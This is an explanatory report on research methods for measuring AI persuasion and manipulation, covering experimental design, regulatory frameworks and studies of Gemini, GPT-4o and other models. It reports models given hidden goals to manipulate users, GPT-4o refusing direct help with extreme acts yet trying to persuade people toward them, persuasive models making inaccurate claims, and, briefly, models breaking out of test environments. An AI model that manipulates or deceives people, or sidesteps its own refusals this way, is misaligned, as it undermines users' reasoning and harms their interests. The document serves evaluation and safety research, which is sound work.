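# Social science methods for measuring AI persuasion and manipulation

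## What persuasion studies measure and who runs them

Persuasion studies of AI test whether an AI system can change what people believe, favour or do. Universities, AI companies and government bodies such as Britain's AI Security Institute run them. Most are experiments in which some people talk to the system or read what it wrote, others do not, and the researchers compare the two groups afterwards. Psychologists have used similar experiments to study persuasive messages since the 1940s, and political scientists have spent decades measuring the effects of election campaigns.

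Persuasion is an intentional attempt to change someone's beliefs, attitudes or behaviour through communication. This includes honest argument, trickery and attempts that fail, so researchers have to decide whether to count attempts or successes. Manipulation is influence that works by bypassing or undermining a person's reasoning, for example through deception. An attitude is a person's evaluation of a policy, person or thing, and researchers usually record it on a rating scale.

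### A ten-minute chat as an experiment

Suppose a city is considering a charge for driving into its centre, and researchers want to know whether an AI can persuade people to support it. They pay 2,000 adults to complete an online questionnaire. Partway through, a computer randomly assigns 1,000 of them to a ten-minute chat with an AI that argues for the charge. The other 1,000 chat with the same AI about houseplants for ten minutes. Then everyone rates the charge from 0 (strongly oppose) to 100 (strongly support). The first group averages 56 and the houseplant group averages 50.

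The 6-point gap is the treatment effect, the average difference in an outcome caused by being assigned to the persuasive message or conversation instead of the control. The people who chatted about houseplants are the control group. They are an active control because they do something similar to the treatment, which keeps the effect of simply chatting with an AI from being mistaken for persuasion. Because the effect is defined by assignment, someone who quits the persuasive chat after a minute still counts in the persuasion group's average. Dropping bored or hostile participants would make the AI look more persuasive than it is.

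Statisticians write Y(1) for the rating a person would give after the persuasive chat and Y(0) for the rating the same person would give after the control chat. The effect on that person is Y(1) − Y(0), which nobody can observe because each participant has only one of the two conversations. But researchers can estimate the average of that difference across all participants if they assign people to the chats at random. Random assignment makes the two groups alike on average in every respect, including those the researchers didn't measure, so they can use the houseplant group's average rating of 50 to estimate what the persuasion group would have answered without the argument.

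If people choose their own chat, those who volunteer to discuss the charge probably liked it more to begin with. For example, if the volunteers averaged 60 beforehand, the rest averaged 45, and the chat adds 6 points, the volunteers finish at 66. That is 21 points above the rest, but 15 of those points existed before the chat. A study that asks the same people before and after, with no control group, can mistake other changes for persuasion. People may change their answers because they have spent ten minutes thinking about the topic or have guessed what the researchers hope to find, and in a follow-up a month later, the news may have changed their views. A control group that answers the same questions at the same times lets researchers account for much of this change, but not for the effect of a guess that only the persuasion group has reason to make.

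To compare a 6-point effect with a result from a study that used a seven-point scale, researchers often divide each effect by the standard deviation (SD), a measure of how widely answers spread. If ratings of the charge have an SD of 25 points, the effect is 6 ÷ 25 = 0.24 SD. With bell-shaped ratings, that would move a person from the middle of the control group to a little above its 59th percentile. But in a sample of like-minded people whose ratings have an SD of only 15, the same 6-point movement is 0.4 SD, so the AI looks much more persuasive even though it moved people no further.

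Percentage points (pp) measure the difference between two percentages. If 46% of the control group would vote for the charge and 51% of the persuasion group would, the effect is 5 pp, or about 50 extra supporters per 1,000 people. The same difference is an 11% relative increase, which sounds bigger. Some studies also use percentage points to report movement on a 0–100 scale. A 6-point rise in the average rating could come from everyone's rating rising slightly, or from one person in ten moving by 60 points while the rest did not move, so it does not mean that six people in a hundred changed sides.

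All of this describes a survey experiment, which takes place inside a questionnaire with paid participants. A field experiment takes place while people go about their ordinary activity. For example, a campaign group might draw 25,000 residents at random from a list of 50,000, send them a link to the chatbot, and later compare how many people in each half signed a petition for the charge. This also measures exposure, meaning whether and how often a persuasive message reaches a person. If 2% of those who get the link open it, and the chat moves each of them by 6 points, the average effect of sending the link is 0.12 points. A survey experiment measures the conversation's effect on people who have it, but a campaign manager, or anyone worried about such a campaign, also needs to know how many people will have it.

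A design from Google DeepMind (2026) follows the same order with more steps. The researchers recruit participants, measure a baseline attitude, and randomly assign each person to a condition without AI or to one of two AI conditions, labelled explicit and non-explicit steering. They then measure the attitude again, give participants a chance to act on it, run a closing survey and debrief everyone. In the debrief, they tell participants what was done to them and why, and correct anything false they were told.

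### What each discipline brings

Social psychology supplies methods for measuring attitudes and theories of why they change. Richard Petty and John Cacioppo's long-standing elaboration likelihood model separates change that comes from thinking hard about arguments from change that comes from cues such as an apparently expert source, and predicts that the first kind lasts longer. That is a reason to ask people again some weeks after the traffic-charge chat. Psychologists would also ask about the charge in several ways and average the answers, because the wording of any one question affects the answer.

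Political scientists have tested persuasion and mobilisation on real electorates. In 1998 Alan Gerber and Donald Green sent canvassers to randomly chosen households in New Haven, Connecticut, then used public records to check who voted. American voter files show whether a person voted, though not for whom, so researchers can measure turnout without relying on anyone's memory or honesty. Decades of such work also help researchers judge whether a 6-point effect is large, by showing what a television advertisement or a doorstep conversation achieves.

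People who investigate influence operations (covert campaigns to sway public opinion) know who runs them, how they use fake accounts, how they find an audience and how often they fail to find one. This knowledge helps researchers decide which experiments are worth running. For example, an experiment in which people chat politely with a labelled AI is a poor model of an operation that floods a comment section under invented names.

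Machine learning researchers contribute access to the model itself. An academic who works through a public chatbot tests the model together with its refusals and any instructions the company has added, any of which may change during the study. A developer can test a version that rarely refuses. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which governs how the company handles the most severe risks from its models, tests for tracked dangers use a version with a negligible rate of safety refusals to approximate what a determined attacker could extract. Developers can also train a model to be more persuasive and measure how persuasive it becomes, or run thousands of conversations across many versions of a prompt.

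### The European Code and Google DeepMind

Regulators now want this mixture of skills in one team. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) sets out how developers of the most capable general-purpose AI models can meet their duties under the EU's AI Act. Signing is voluntary, but signatories must staff their evaluations with people who combine technical expertise with knowledge of the particular risk. The Code suggests qualifications such as a relevant doctorate or three years' work in the field. Signatories must also give evaluators enough time and adequate access to the model, including, where appropriate, to the version with the fewest safety measures. The Code gives 20 working days as an example of a suitable minimum for most risks. Outside evaluators must also test the model, unless it is similar to one already judged safe or the developer has searched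 for qualified evaluators and found none.

According to CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, signatories to the Code must always assess four risks: harmful manipulation; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyber attacks; and loss of control over a model. The Code describes harmful manipulation as "strategic distortion of human behaviour or beliefs", aimed at large populations or high-stakes decision-makers, through persuasion, deception or personalised targeting. It specifically mentions exchanges of several turns and influence that people cannot reasonably detect.

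A survey experiment fits only part of that definition. The ten-minute chat has several turns, and its participants can be drawn from a large population, but they have agreed to take part in a study and are not finance ministers. "Distortion" is even harder to identify. If the AI gave accurate reasons for the traffic charge and people found them good, a 6-point effect is evidence of persuasive power but not of manipulation. The definition includes no test for distinguishing the two.

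The European Commission text is more exact about the quality of evidence, and much of its vocabulary comes from experimental science. Evaluations need internal validity, meaning results free of methodological flaws within the test setting. The text's examples include large enough samples, statistical power (the probability that a study will detect an effect of a given size if the effect exists) and control of confounding variables. Evaluations also need external validity, which signatories can support by documenting how the test differs from the real world, and other researchers must be able to reproduce the results. The Code leaves the design open. Its appendix on evaluations does not prescribe a persuasion experiment with human participants, so a developer could try to meet the standard with an automated test.

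Google DeepMind's safety framework also covers manipulation. The framework sets Critical Capability Levels, thresholds at which a model may pose a heightened risk of severe harm unless the company adds protections. Google DeepMind (2025) added a level for harmful manipulation in September 2025. When the company described its persuasion experiment in March 2026, it called the level exploratory and said it was meant to track models that someone could misuse to change beliefs and behaviour systematically. The next revision, version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), came out in April 2026 and still lists harmful manipulation among its misuse risks, alongside weapons and cyber attacks, according to *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* in the newsletter frontierrisk.

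### OpenAI's removal of persuasion

The first version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, issued in December 2023 (OpenAI, 2023), treated persuasion as a tracked risk with graded thresholds. At the highest threshold, "Critical", a model could get almost anyone to act on a belief that ran against their own natural interest. OpenAI scored models on persuasion before release, in part with a test built on arguments from a Reddit forum. Version 2, dated 15 April 2025, dropped persuasion as a tracked risk.

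OpenAI's stated reason is that persuasion does not fit its new criteria for inclusion. It now tracks a capability only if the risk is plausible, measurable, severe, "net new" (impossible at that scale or cost with the tools of about 2021) and "instantaneous or irremediable". Severe means thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. OpenAI does not assess persuasion against each criterion, though it points to its definition of severe harm. It says many of the problems need solutions across society, such as standards for labelling where content came from. It says it will deal with the rest through rules for model behaviour, a ban on using its products for political campaigning or lobbying, and investigations of misuse.

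*OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025), an article in Fortune, collects reactions to OpenAI's decision to downgrade persuasion as a risk. Courtney Radsch, who works on AI ethics at Brookings and other institutes, objected that the decision "ignores context", since persuasion may be gravely dangerous to children, people who know little about AI, or those living under authoritarian governments. Oren Etzioni, a former head of the Allen Institute for AI, called it a mistake at a time when models were growing more persuasive. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology worried about companies downgrading risks just as their systems come close to posing them. An anonymous AI safety researcher outside OpenAI defended the change, saying that terms of service seemed a reasonable way to handle malicious persuasion because it is less clearly defined than a weapons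 risk and difficult to evaluate before release.

Radsch objects to how high OpenAI sets its threshold for harm. Harm to particular children or dissidents can be terrible and still fall far short of thousands of deaths, so OpenAI could accept the point and keep its decision. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, uses the framework's own criteria to criticize the decision. Mowshowitz accepts that harms people can repair once they start may belong elsewhere, but doubts that persuasion is one of them, because people who have been persuaded will not want to undo it. A sufficiently persuasive model could even convince its users that it was not persuasive. Mowshowitz also objects that OpenAI did not keep persuasion as a "research category", the framework's lower tier for risks that need more study before anyone can measure them rigorously.

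The strength of that argument depends on effect sizes. If a conversation moves people a few points and the movement fades, the harm seems repairable and OpenAI's classification is defensible for today's models. Mowshowitz is worried about much stronger systems, which no experiment on today's models can rule out. But that is a reason to measure persuasion repeatedly, and the lower tier would have committed OpenAI to developing such measurements. The anonymous researcher is only partly right about the difficulty. A company can run the ten-minute chat on an unreleased model, but it cannot find out before release who will use the model for propaganda or how many people they will reach.

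### Where OpenAI stands now

Harmful manipulation has since returned in a second OpenAI document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*. OpenAI published it in May 2026 to show how the company complies with new laws, including California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the European rules (OpenAI, 2026). The framework lists harmful manipulation as one of four systemic risks and mentions influence operations and election interference. It defines three tiers of model capability for each of the other three risks, but none for manipulation. OpenAI calls its approach to manipulation "exploratory" and holds that monitoring after release may suit these risks better than evaluating models beforehand.

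The older Preparedness Framework remained in force alongside it. On 1 September 2026, OpenAI still judged a new model by that framework in *Path to Astra*, which linked to the April 2025 announcement. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that a rewrite was already under way. The reported reasons concerned cyber capabilities and models that had broken out of their test environments, and did not include persuasion.

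OpenAI's preference for monitoring fits poorly with the European Code, whose appendix on evaluations contains no exemption for manipulation. The question has had legal force since 2 August 2026, when the European Commission began enforcing the AI Act's rules, according to its *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*. Monitoring can catch an account that is mass-producing propaganda, which a survey experiment cannot do, but it has no control group, so it cannot show what the propaganda's readers would have believed without it.

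## Deciding whether to measure attempts, success or harm

A study can measure how often a model tries to manipulate people (its propensity), how often it changes what they believe or do (its efficacy), or whether they end up worse off (harm). Researchers have to choose early because each option needs a different experiment. They can measure propensity from transcripts alone, even if the model was talking to a simulated person. To measure efficacy, they need human participants and a control group. To measure harm, they also need a standard for what would have been good for each participant.

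A model can score high on one measure and low on another. A chatbot that tries to frighten every user but doesn't persuade any of them has high propensity and no efficacy. A chatbot that uses accurate facts to persuade thousands of people to get a useful vaccine has high efficacy and leaves them better off.

### Process harm and outcome harm

Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind measured both propensity and efficacy in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*. They treat manipulation as persuasion that deliberately circumvents or weakens a person's capacity to reason, for example by exploiting a cognitive bias or misrepresenting information. Rational persuasion instead has open goals and offers relevant facts and sound reasons that the listener can examine. They count deception as a special case of manipulation but exclude coercion because it works by removing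 options.

On this definition, every act of manipulation, even an unsuccessful one, does process harm because it fails to respect the person's ability to decide for themselves. Outcome harm occurs only if the manipulation changes a belief or an action in a way that goes against the person's interests. If a chatbot frightens a smoker into quitting with invented statistics, it does process harm, but the smoker is probably better off.

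Akbulut and colleagues tracked the process for a practical reason. Before release, a developer can observe what a model writes but not how it will affect users. If manipulative messages reliably predicted whether people changed their minds, developers could count those messages and run fewer human trials.

Other definitions depend on the outcome. The EU's AI Act prohibits manipulative techniques only when they cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm. Google DeepMind isn't consistent about this. *Protecting people from harmful manipulation* (King, 2026), the company's announcement of the study, describes manipulation as tricking people into harmful choices, but the paper's definition doesn't require the choices to be harmful. The company's safety threshold for manipulation also depends on outcomes. According to its *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), a model reaches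 the threshold only if severe harm could reasonably follow, so merely producing more manipulative messages than its predecessor would not be enough.

### The experiment on Gemini 3 Pro

The 2026 evaluation consisted of nine studies, one for each combination of three subjects (public policy, finance and health) and three countries. It had 10,101 participants: 3,749 in the United States, 3,590 in Britain and 2,762 in India. The researchers randomly assigned about a third of them to each of three conditions:

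- **Explicit steering:** Gemini 3 Pro had a hidden goal, such as winning support for a policy, and instructions to use specific manipulative techniques.
- **Non-explicit steering:** Gemini had a hidden goal but no instruction to manipulate. Its instructions told it not to deceive the participant or invent misinformation.
- **Information cards:** Participants had no conversation and turned over cards with short written arguments.

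The conversations lasted at least five exchanges. Like the conversations, the cards were one-sided. In the finance study, for example, participants saw three cards praising one fund and three criticising the other. The experiment compares one-sided conversation with one-sided reading, so it can't show what people would have thought if nobody had argued with them.

In the policy studies, participants rated proposals such as letting British police use live facial recognition in public. In the finance studies, they divided a hypothetical sum, $1,000 in the American version, between a steady fund and a risky one. In the health studies, they chose between two invented supplements, one stronger and one with fewer risks.

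Participants gave an answer from 0 to 100 before and after exposure to the model or cards. The researchers counted a belief as flipped if someone started on the opposite side from the model or cards and crossed the midpoint. For people who started neutral or in agreement, they counted a belief as strengthened if the answer moved at least half of the remaining distance to the end of the scale. These cut-offs discard information about how far people moved. For example, a move from 49 to 51 counts as a flip, but a move from 5 to 45 does not.

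Participants also had two chances to act. In the policy studies they could sign a petition and give up part of a bonus to support a campaign group. In finance they could ask to see an adviser and stake a bonus on their investment plan. In health they could ask to see an adviser and trade some of their bonus for a trial of the supplement.

The table gives the share of participants who showed each outcome, calculated from the study's counts. An asterisk marks a difference from the cards that is statistically significant after correction for multiple tests.

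| Outcome | Subject | Cards | Non-explicit steering | Explicit steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belief strengthened | Policy | 47% | 55%* | 56%* |
| | Finance | 17% | 42%* | 49%* |
| | Health | 58% | 50%* | 59% |
| Belief flipped | Policy | 31% | 46%* | 49%* |
| | Finance | 35% | 62%* | 65%* |
| | Health | 46% | 41% | 55%* |
| Signed petition or asked for advice | Policy | 34% | 39%* | 40%* |
| | Finance | 17% | 19% | 20% |
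| | Health | 20% | 21% | 21% |
| Gave, staked or traded money | Policy | 12% | 15% | 15% |
| | Finance | 52% | 60%* | 62%* |
| | Health | 10% | 10% | 11% |

Gemini had its largest effects in finance. Akbulut and colleagues report these effects as odds ratios, which can make them seem larger than they are. Under explicit steering, 316 people strengthened their belief and 328 did not, so the odds were 316 ÷ 328 = 0.96. With the cards, the odds were 99 ÷ 489 = 0.20. Dividing the first by the second gives an odds ratio of 4.76, but the share of people who strengthened their belief was slightly less than three times as high under explicit steering (49%) as with the cards (17%).

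In health, the cards strengthened beliefs more than Gemini did under non-explicit steering. The health cards were unusually persuasive, perhaps because the researchers presented them as reviews by other people who had tried the supplements. Participants also found the health chatbot repetitive, and under non-explicit steering they rated its knowledge 2.8 out of 5, against 4.3 in policy. The researchers suspect that safety training on medical topics made its conversation duller. Gemini's weak result in health may therefore reflect strong cards and a poor chatbot more than any special resistance among people choosing supplements.

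Results also differed by country. India differed significantly from Britain or the United States in 22 of 24 comparisons, while Britain and the United States differed significantly from each other in 5 of the 12 comparisons listed in the paper's appendix. Indian participants were more likely to sign, donate, seek advice or trade their bonus in the policy and health studies, though their beliefs strengthened less often. American participants were more likely than British ones to donate and to strengthen their policy beliefs.

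But these comparisons pool all three conditions, including the cards. They show that people in some countries changed their answers or took action more often, regardless of condition. To find out whether Gemini itself is more persuasive in India, researchers would have to compare the difference between the chatbot and card results across countries.

### Why more manipulative messages did not mean more success

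To measure propensity, the researchers used a second language model to check Gemini's messages for eight manipulative cues: appeals to fear, appeals to guilt, maligning an out-group, false promises, false urgency, pressure to conform, attempts to make people doubt their surroundings, and attempts to make them doubt their own perceptions. The second model flagged at least one cue in 30.3% of messages under explicit steering and in 8.8% under non-explicit steering.

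In the policy studies, explicit steering produced more cues but almost no more success. Beliefs flipped in 49% of cases under explicit steering and 46% under non-explicit steering. The gap was about one point for strengthened beliefs, about 1.5 points for petitions and close to zero for donations. None of these differences was significant.

One likely reason is that most messages contained no cue in either condition, so most of the persuasion may have come from ordinary one-sided argument. The cues also seem to have had opposing effects. People changed their minds less often in conversations that contained appeals to fear or guilt, and more often in conversations where Gemini maligned an out-group or cast doubt on other people and institutions. These are correlations, and the researchers did not correct them for the number of cues and outcomes they checked. If Gemini appealed to fear when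 a participant resisted, the resistance would explain both the appeal and the failure to persuade.

Errors by the judge could also hide a relationship. It was about 95% accurate on clear examples but only 57% accurate on a harder set with many borderline cases.

Telling a model to manipulate (explicit steering) was more effective than non-explicit steering in 3 of the 12 comparisons, none of them on policy. In health, 55% of beliefs flipped under explicit steering and 41% under non-explicit steering. Explicit steering also strengthened significantly more beliefs in both health and finance. The researchers had checked their judge only on policy conversations and did not count cues in health or finance, so it is unknown whether cues were associated with success there.

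Google DeepMind had reported a similar result in November 2025, from an earlier version of the experiment with 610 British participants. Gemini 3 Pro used manipulative cues more often than its predecessor, Gemini 2.5 Pro, but the company found no significant difference in how well the two models changed minds.

Kowal, Timm and colleagues (2026), at the AI safety research organisation FAR.AI, objected in *Revisiting Frontier LLMs’ Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* that the experiment was too small to support much reassurance. They pointed out that the estimated odds of a flipped belief had more than doubled between the two models, with error bars that covered almost the whole chart. They concluded that Gemini 3 Pro was most likely more persuasive as well as more willing to persuade. They are right that a study this imprecise can't rule out a large increase, but it is also weak evidence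 for one. The study of 10,101 people doesn't settle the matter because it didn't include Gemini 2.5 Pro.

For the next model, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) reports a maximum odds ratio of 3.6 for belief change, the same as for Gemini 3 Pro and below the alert threshold. These figures depend on the cards as well as the model, so a developer who made the cards more convincing would make the next model look safer.

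### FAR.AI's test of willingness

FAR.AI's Attempt-to-Persuade evaluation measures whether a model tries to persuade, regardless of whether it succeeds. *It's the Thought that Counts* (Kowal, Timm et al., 2025) defines an attempt as any content with the apparent goal of shaping, reinforcing or changing someone's beliefs, attitudes or intended actions. The researchers instruct a model to persuade a user of a given statement. A second model plays the user, who starts out strongly opposed, and the two exchange messages for three rounds. A judge model then labels each of the persuader's messages as an attempt or not, while a separate tool identifies refusals.

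The 600 statements range from harmless opinions to incitement to torture and mass murder. The researchers do not score whether the simulated user is convinced, because a language model may not react as a person would. They also argue that an attempt that fails on one listener may work on another. When three researchers labelled a sample of messages, excluding outright refusals, their majority label matched the judge's 84% of the time. The judge did little better than chance when grading how hard a model was trying on a 100-step scale, so the researchers kept to a yes-or-no label.

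Researchers can use this design to test whether a model will try to recruit people for terrorism without exposing anyone to the attempt. Using it also revealed a gap that ordinary safety tests could miss. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, refused all 100 requests for direct help with extreme acts, but when told to persuade someone else to commit the same acts, it tried in 59 of 100 cases.

Kowal and colleagues tested newer models in their February 2026 update. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 almost never attempted persuasion on the most extreme topics. Gemini 3 Pro did so about 90% of the time, compared with 35% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. But Gemini 3 Pro was set to do little reasoning before answering, and its rate fell to about 25% when it reasoned more. Removing two sentences from the instructions also lowered the rate, from about 90% to 75%. One of those sentences told the model to persuade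 as if its life depended on it.

Propensity scores therefore depend heavily on what researchers ask the model. Google DeepMind reports that outside testers gave Gemini 3 Pro about 75,000 prompts on subjects such as extremism and threats to democracy, and found few overtly harmful responses. That doesn't contradict FAR.AI's result if few of those prompts told the model to persuade someone of an extreme view.

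FAR.AI and Google DeepMind also mean different things by propensity. FAR.AI counts any attempt to persuade, including honest argument, and judges the danger by the topic. Google DeepMind counts manipulative techniques on everyday topics. King notes that the company separately tests its safeguards on subjects such as terrorism and child safety. A low count of manipulative cues in a debate about railways is not evidence that the model would refuse to help a terrorist recruiter.

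Both tests give the model someone to persuade, so they measure how it follows instructions more than what it does unprompted. Google DeepMind came closer to measuring unprompted behaviour by simulating conversations in which it asked Gemini only to help a user reach a decision. The judge found cues in 1.9% of those messages. In simulated conversations where Gemini had a hidden goal but no instruction to manipulate, the figure was 22.3%, compared with 8.8% in conversations with real people. The researchers think the gap arises because simulated users behave differently from real ones.

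### A true argument for a bad investment

Suppose a woman has saved $10,000 for a house deposit that she must pay next year. She plans to put all of it in the steady fund from the finance study, which might gain 8% in a good year or lose 2% in a bad one. A chatbot with hidden instructions to promote the risky fund tells her, truthfully, that it could gain 25% in a good year, but leaves out that it could lose 25% in a bad one. She puts all her money in the risky fund, the year is bad, and she loses $2,500 instead of $200.

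If a chatbot talked a nervous saver out of a steady fund and into a risky one, an efficacy study would record a flipped belief. It would record the same result if the chatbot had moved her the other way, because the researchers assigned the direction of persuasion at random. FAR.AI's judge would record an attempt, but on a topic far from its extreme category. The count of manipulative cues would probably be zero if the chatbot made no threats or false promises and didn't hurry her.

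Yet the conversation fits Google DeepMind's definition of manipulation fairly well. The chatbot hid its goal and left out the fact she most needed, which prevented her from weighing the risk. All advocacy is selective, and the study's own control group read one-sided cards, but readers of a campaign leaflet know that it is advocacy and can discount it. If the chatbot had said at the start that it was promoting the risky fund, the process would have been more honest, though she might have lost just as much money.

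The loss alone is not enough to identify manipulation either. Suppose the same chatbot gives the same pitch to a 25-year-old saving for retirement, who has decades to recover from a bad year. The chatbot has manipulated both people by the paper's definition, but by the definition in King's announcement it may have manipulated only the woman, because only her choice was harmful.

Checking the fund's price a year later wouldn't be enough to measure that harm. If the fund had gained 25%, she would have been richer, but she would still have risked money she couldn't afford to lose. Researchers would need to ask participants beforehand about their needs and tolerance for risk, then judge each choice against those answers. Because it would be unethical to let people lose their deposits, Akbulut and colleagues used invented funds and small bonuses, and treated changes in belief and behaviour as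 a proxy for harm.

Researchers could at least test whether the omission mattered by telling participants about the possible 25% loss after the chat and letting them choose again. If many more of them moved their money back than in a comparison group that had heard about the loss during the chat, the omission probably swayed their decision.

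## Choosing the issues and the participants

In a persuasion study, the choice of issues and participants can matter more than the choice of model. In Google DeepMind's studies, for example, Gemini 3 Pro strengthened far more beliefs about investment than the information cards did, but it had no such advantage on health supplements. In one large study from December 2025, chatbots moved British adults by about 9 points out of 100 on policy questions. In another from the same month, they moved Americans by only 2 or 3 points on whether they preferred Donald Trump or Kamala Harris.

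### Why some opinions move more easily

In his influential book *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion* (1992), the political scientist John Zaller argued that most people have no finished opinion on most issues. They have a loose store of considerations, or reasons to lean one way or the other, and they answer a survey question based on whichever ones come to mind.

Suppose one resident has heard two reasons for the traffic charge and two against, and rates it 50. If the AI offers four new reasons in favour and the resident accepts them, six of the eight now favour the charge and the rating rises to 75. If a second resident had already heard twenty reasons on each side, accepting four new ones would bring the total in favour to 24 out of 44, and the rating would rise only to 55. Arguments the second resident already knew would not change the rating.

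Before a message can add to the store, a person has to receive it (notice and understand it) and then accept it:

P(change) = P(receive) × P(accept, once received)

People who pay more attention to politics are more likely to receive a message, but less likely to accept it if it conflicts with their values, because they recognise which side it comes from and know the counterarguments. People who pay a moderate amount of attention therefore often change their views the most. The invented figures below show why an experiment can produce a different pattern.

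| Attention to politics | Receive it in ordinary life | Accept it, once received | Change in ordinary life | Change if 95% receive it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 10% | 60% | 6% | 57% |
| Middling | 50% | 40% | 20% | 38% |
| High | 90% | 10% | 9% | 10% |

Paid participants have to read what the AI writes, so nearly all of them receive the message, and those who pay the least attention to politics become the easiest to persuade. Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025), in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, ran experiments on voters in the United States, Canada and Poland. In the paper's peer-review file, published by Nature, they report smaller effects among people who were more involved in politics. This fits the last column, and it means that a survey experiment finds its largest effects among people who would rarely open a political chatbot at home.

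Party loyalty gives people a quick reason to reject a message. *Accurate Information Can Substantially and Durably Increase Republicans Beliefs in Election Integrity* (2026) describes doubt about elections as a central part of Republican identity. It cites a survey in which 64% of Republicans and 11% of Democrats lacked confidence, after the 2020 American election, that the vote had been fair. People don't have this reason to reject a message when the parties have not taken sides on the issue. Researchers can also weaken the effect of party loyalty by how they describe the AI to participants. Lin and colleagues described theirs as neutral and non-judgemental, although Nature Asia (2025) reported that participants knew it would try to persuade them. Participants would probably be more resistant to a chatbot that carried a party's logo.

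The scale also limits how far people can move. Someone who rates the traffic charge 90 out of 100 can rise only 10 points, however good the argument. When Lin and colleagues asked Americans how likely they were to vote, the median answer was already 100%. Among Harris supporters who started below 100%, those who talked to the pro-Harris AI ended 5.2 points more likely to vote than those who talked to the pro-Trump AI. Among those who started at 100%, the gap was 0.5 points.

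Opponents of a position can look unusually persuadable because supporters have less room to move up the rating scale. If an AI closes 15% of the distance between each person's rating and the top of a 100-point scale, someone at 20 moves 12 points and someone at 80 moves 3.

### Extreme attitudes and strong attitudes

An extreme attitude is near either end of the response scale. A strong attitude is one that a person holds with certainty, considers important and keeps over time. People often confuse the two because they tend to go together, but someone can answer 100 on a question about psychedelic drugs after first thinking about the issue a minute earlier. Another person may rate abortion policy at 60 after years of reflection and never change that rating.

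The extremity of an attitude is easy to measure. On a 0–100 scale it is the distance from 50, so ratings of 10 and 90 are equally extreme. Researchers measure certainty and importance by asking directly, for example "How certain are you of your opinion?" and "How important is this issue to you personally?" They should ask before the conversation, because the conversation may change the answers. Stability takes longer to measure because researchers have to ask about the attitude twice, some weeks apart and before any persuasion, and compare each person's answers.

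Many studies compare people only by their initial position on the attitude scale. This shows whether extreme attitudes resist persuasion, but not whether strongly held ones do. Even when a study measures certainty well, a difference in persuasion between certain and uncertain people is only a correlation, since people who are certain may also be older, more partisan or better informed.

### The British study of 707 issues

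In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) tested 19 models on 76,977 British adults. Participants rated their agreement with several statements on one issue, talked to an AI for two to ten turns, and rated the statements again. The average conversation lasted seven turns and nine minutes. A control group had no persuasive conversation.

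For the first set of conversations, the researchers chose ten positions from YouGov polls that had moderate public support, which left room for people's opinions to change. They then built a much larger list, starting with 611 topics from YouGov's website. They used GPT-4o to remove topics that were irrelevant to British politics, too specific to Britain or about named individuals. They added 360 positions that GPT-4o had written across 15 policy areas, half of them liberal and half conservative. After a final check by hand, 697 positions remained.

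A computer randomly chose each participant's issue, the model, any extra training for persuasion, whether the AI received personal information about the participant, and which of eight persuasive strategies it followed. Some participants read a fixed 200-word message instead of having a conversation. These random choices let the researchers estimate how much each feature added to the treatment effect, which averaged 9.4 percentage points across the conditions they compared. The table gives the effect without each feature and the gain from adding it.

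| Feature | Effect without it | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation instead of a fixed message (GPT-4.5) | 6.9 pp | 3.6 pp |
| Instruction to use facts and evidence | 8.3 pp | 2.3 pp |
| Choosing the most persuasive reply, open models | 7.3 pp | 2.3 pp |
| Choosing the most persuasive reply, companies' own models | 9.8 pp | 0.6 pp |
| Ten times more computing power in training (predicted) | 10.6 pp | 1.6 pp |
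| Personal information about the participant | 8.5 pp | 0.4 pp |

The researchers trained a second model on earlier conversations to choose the most persuasive reply. At each turn, it scored at least a dozen possible replies, and the AI sent the highest-scoring one. Developers' ordinary training also affected how persuasive a model was. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o shifted people's opinions by 11.8 points and the August 2024 version by 8.6, although the two were thought to be the same size.

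People who initially disagreed with the AI's position moved by 15.2 points on average, well above the overall figure. They had more room to move, so the larger shift does not show that their attitudes were weaker or that the AI was especially good at arguing with opponents.

The best explanation Hackenburg and colleagues found for differences in persuasiveness was the number of factual claims an AI made. When they told GPT-4o's March 2025 version to use facts and evidence, it made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation, compared with fewer than 10 under other instructions. Across the eight strategies, each extra claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. But telling a model to use evidence may also make it sound more expert or keep it on the subject, so the 0.3 points doesn't isolate the effect of one more claim.

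Accuracy fell as persuasion rose. A fact-checking model rated 81% of claims as more accurate than not, and its ratings agreed well with those of professional fact-checkers. For the March 2025 version of GPT-4o, the share was 62% when it was told to use facts and 78% under other instructions. In the most persuasive combinations, which moved people by 15.9 points, the AI made about 22 claims per conversation, and nearly 30% of them were inaccurate.

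The false claims may have been a side effect. When the researchers told one large model to make things up, it made more inaccurate claims but was no more persuasive. AISI's *How do AI models persuade?* suggests that a model that keeps adding claims eventually runs out of reliable ones. If so, accuracy will also depend on the issue, because some positions have more good evidence behind them than others.

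### Three elections and a ballot measure

Information should persuade people less if they have already heard it. Lin and colleagues studied the 2024 US presidential election, where most people already had. In late August and early September 2024, 2,306 Americans had three rounds of conversation with an AI that argued for either Trump or Harris. Each participant first chose the policy or the personal quality in a candidate that mattered most to them, and the AI argued about that. The researchers later ran similar experiments before the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland.

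Participants said how they would vote if the election were held that day. The table shows how many more people chose a candidate after talking to the AI that supported that candidate than after talking to the one that supported the rival.

| Election | Candidate | Difference in vote choice |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Harris | 3.1 pp |
| | Trump | 2.2 pp |
| Canada | Mark Carney | 8.4 pp |
| | Pierre Poilievre | 9.8 pp |
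| Poland | Rafał Trzaskowski | 9.5 pp |
| | Karol Nawrocki | 6.3 pp |

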